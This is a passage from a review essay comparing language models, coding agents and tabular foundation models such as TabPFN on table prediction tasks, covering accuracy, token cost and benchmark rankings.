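The 7.42-point lead is poor evidence that text works better than boosted trees, because either the two models had different test rows or some of the figures are wrong. The test set had 2,000 rows, a fifth of the data. XGBoost's accuracy of 97.75% means it made 45 errors, and its F1 score then implies that it detected 56 failures. DistilBERT's accuracy of 99.25% means it made 15 errors, and its F1 score implies that it detected about 28 failures. On the same rows, DistilBERT would have missed at least 28 failures, which is more than its total number of errors. The paper also gives two different ratios of normal records to failures, 24 to 1 and 49 to 1.

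The results on wide tables are also hard to interpret. One semiconductor manufacturing dataset has 590 columns, but Hayat and colleagues limited DistilBERT's input to 512 tokens, fewer than one per column. Either GPT-4o left out many of the values or the software cut the text short. On this dataset, DistilBERT beat XGBoost by only 1.01 points on F1, and its overall accuracy was 67.09%, compared with XGBoost's 84.39%. Hayat and colleagues call for further validation of their most striking result, 99.10% accuracy on gas-sensor data where the next-best method reached 76.67%.

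The gap between trained and prompted models is more convincing. With no examples, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 49.14% on the machine data, apparently averaged over the two classes, while DistilBERT scored 87.50% after fine-tuning. A model that never predicted a failure would also score 49.14% if 68 of the 2,000 test machines had failed.

Rabbani, Kowsar and Samad (2025), in *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models*, ran a simpler test with plain sentences such as "Age is 63." They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters, on ten datasets. In one version they trained all its weights, and in the other they froze the model and trained only a classifier on top. These are some of the AUCs:

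| Dataset | Boosted trees | All weights trained | Model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.637 |
| Blood transfusion | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.661 |
| Heart disease | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Steel plate faults | 0.964 | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Sepsis | 0.959 | 0.873 | 0.618 |
| Average rank, all ten datasets | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Other methods beat the fine-tuned model on diabetes and blood transfusion, the only two datasets with fewer than ten features, although according to the paper's abstract it outperforms other methods on tables that small. On diabetes, boosted trees and FeatLLM (0.829) both scored slightly higher, and on blood transfusion a small neural network scored 0.762. Still, boosted trees led by only 0.008 on diabetes, so a small language model can evidently predict diabetes from written-out numbers about as well as they can, once all its weights have been trained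 on the task. It takes much longer to train, at 52 seconds for the heart data compared with 0.1 for the trees.

Text can also be the output when the task is to predict a quantity. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a model that takes a system's state as a string and outputs a number. The final prediction is the average of several sampled answers. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) uses special tokens for the sign, exponent and digits, so 72.5 becomes a plus sign, an exponent of −1 and the digits 7, 2 and 5, meaning 725 × 10⁻¹. This format covers large and small numbers without rescaling.

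*RELISH* (2026), like *MoMaTune*, objects to written answers because the usual training loss doesn't account for how far off a wrong number is. *RELISH* keeps the text input but uses a small trained component to compute the number from the frozen model's internal vectors.

### The cost of prompting with a whole table

Prompting without fine-tuning becomes impractical as tables grow. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate the cost for a table with 100,000 rows and 20 numeric columns:

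```
100,000 rows × 20 columns         =  2 million values
2 million values × 8 tokens       =  16 million tokens
16 million tokens × $5 a million  =  $80 per attempt
$80 × 25 train/test splits        =  $2,000 for a full evaluation
```

This leaves out the labels, the instructions and the model's answers. The table wouldn't fit anyway, because a million-token context window holds about 6,250 such rows. Garnelo and Czarnecki used only small tables in their experiments, and the input tokens still cost about $940.

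### Letting the model write code

A language model with a code tool doesn't need to read the table. For the diabetes data, it could write:

```
data  = pd.read_csv("patients.csv")
new   = pd.read_csv("new_patients.csv")
cols  = ["age", "diastolic_bp", "glucose", "bmi", "pedigree"]
model = LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000).fit(data[cols], data["diabetes"])
risk  = model.predict_proba(new[cols])[:, 1]
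```

The program contains the column names but none of the patients' values, so its length is the same for 100 patients as for 100,000. A person can also read it to check which columns it uses.

*Schemas That Hold* (2026) measured this advantage in a related task, loading scientific tables into databases. The system never gives its language models the full data. One dataset with 34.7 million values cost a median of $0.29 per run, while another with only 78,900 values cost $0.41 because its 526 distinct column names made the prompt longer.

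*SleuthBench* (2026), a test of data analysis, also gives its models a Python tool instead of the table. The paper justifies this by citing studies from 2024 as evidence that language models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell. Claude Opus 4.6 has since copied a column almost perfectly from tables with up to 60 columns. Combining columns is harder for language models, but code can do it exactly.

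*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a coding agent predicts. The agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had six hours per dataset to train and combine any models except TabFM, Google's tabular foundation model. In a second setup, the agent could only write code around TabFM, for example to clean the data or add columns.

They used TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that its maintainers selected from 1,053, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Its scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. On the usual scale, a method with a 400-point lead should win about ten of eleven comparisons.

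| Method | Elo |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned | 1360 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | 1420 |
| Coding agent, free choice of models | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3, automated model selection for 4 hours | 1490 |
| TabFM alone | 1785 |
| Coding agent with TabFM | 1980 |

The agent with a free choice should beat tuned XGBoost about 65% of the time, which prompted language models rarely do when labels are plentiful. But it did slightly worse than AutoGluon, which uses no language model. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from TabFM.

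The agent adds knowledge that TabFM lacks, because TabFM ignores column names. Its language model interprets the columns using what it learned from text, and a numerical model handles the values. On a dataset about aircraft wing noise, the agent recognised the physics from names such as "frequency" and "free-stream-velocity". It added a column for the Strouhal number, a frequency times a length divided by a speed. With this and similar columns, the error fell from 1.073 to 0.888. Across datasets with meaningful names or descriptions, such pipelines reduced TabFM's error by 7 to 8%, compared with 2 to 3% on the others.

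These gains may be somewhat smaller in practice. Some of the added columns count how often a value occurs in the labelled and unlabelled rows together, which is impossible if new patients arrive one at a time. Gemini may also have memorised published solutions to these public datasets.

A long search also uses many tokens. Fu and colleagues' five setups with TabFM used 25 to 238 million prompt tokens per dataset, more than the 16 million for the whole table above, though the finished program can score new rows without using more. Shorter searches can also work. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten open models 4, 10 or 20 minutes on four prediction contests, and average results improved with more time.

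### Models that take numbers directly

A tabular foundation model learns from a labelled table much as a prompted language model does, with no change to its weights. Its pretraining is mostly on artificial tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, describes the current version of TabPFN. For the diabetes patients, it would work like this:

1. It rescales each column and represents each value in three ways: as the rescaled number, as waves with learned frequencies, and as a rank among the labelled patients. The rank of a glucose reading stays the same if someone replaces the whole column with its logarithm.
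2. It combines the values in each row into one vector per patient.
3. The new patient's vector attends to the vectors of the labelled patients.
4. The attention weights on those patients' labels give the prediction.

In simplified form, the last step is

```
P(diabetes) = α_1·y_1 + α_2·y_2 + … + α_n·y_n
```

where *y_j* is 1 if patient *j* has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. If three patients get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third have diabetes, the predicted chance is 0.7. By default, the software averages eight such predictions, each from a differently ordered copy of the table.

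The best version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena in September 2026. It beat the strongest competing tabular foundation model on 57% of the train/test splits and the strongest method that isn't a tabular foundation model on 96%. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, ran this evaluation, and one of its researchers helped create TabArena. But Google's researchers, who have a rival model, also rank the previous TabPFN well above tuned boosted trees. The ranking doesn't include Fu and colleagues' agents, which beat TabFM by a wider margin than the standard TabPFN-3.5 did.

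Direct comparisons between tabular models and language models are small. *TabICLv2* (2026) introduces another tabular foundation model and compares it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 on nine datasets. The language models were competitive when given 8 labelled rows, but TabICLv2 was ahead from 16 rows onwards. Çelik and Purucker, however, write that language models do well with up to 64 labelled rows.

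Tabular models are also fast. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a single prediction took about 1 second with an older TabPFN and 1.5 seconds with TabICLv2, on a machine with powerful graphics processors. Predictions take longer with more labelled rows. TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features, so the table with 100,000 rows would fit easily.

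On BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, tuned neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables, on predictions about later dates, and on groups missing from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital. The licence for TabPFN-3.5's downloadable weights also forbids commercial use, including using the predictions for a company's internal decisions.

Embedding vectors can go into a tabular model as ordinary columns. In one benchmark that mixes tables with text and images, the standard procedure uses principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to 30 numbers before adding it to the table. *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (2025) reports that embeddings from language models improved neural networks for tables, although the networks generally still trailed other methods such as boosted trees.

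### What to try first

The advice below on sensors is partly a judgement. A classifier trained directly on the signal avoids the tokeniser, but it can't answer questions in words.

| Situation | Try first | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels and meaningful columns | A text prompt with the column names and a description of the task | A tabular model from about 16 labelled rows |
| Many numeric columns | A tabular foundation model, or code that fits boosted trees | A tuned neural network for very large tables, later dates or new groups |
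| Long sensor series | A classifier or forecasting model trained on the signal | Soft tokens or cross-attention in an open model, if the answer must be in words |
| Embeddings from another model | A linear classifier or tabular model, with the vector's entries as columns | Soft tokens, if a language model must combine the vector with text and swapping the tokens lowers its score |
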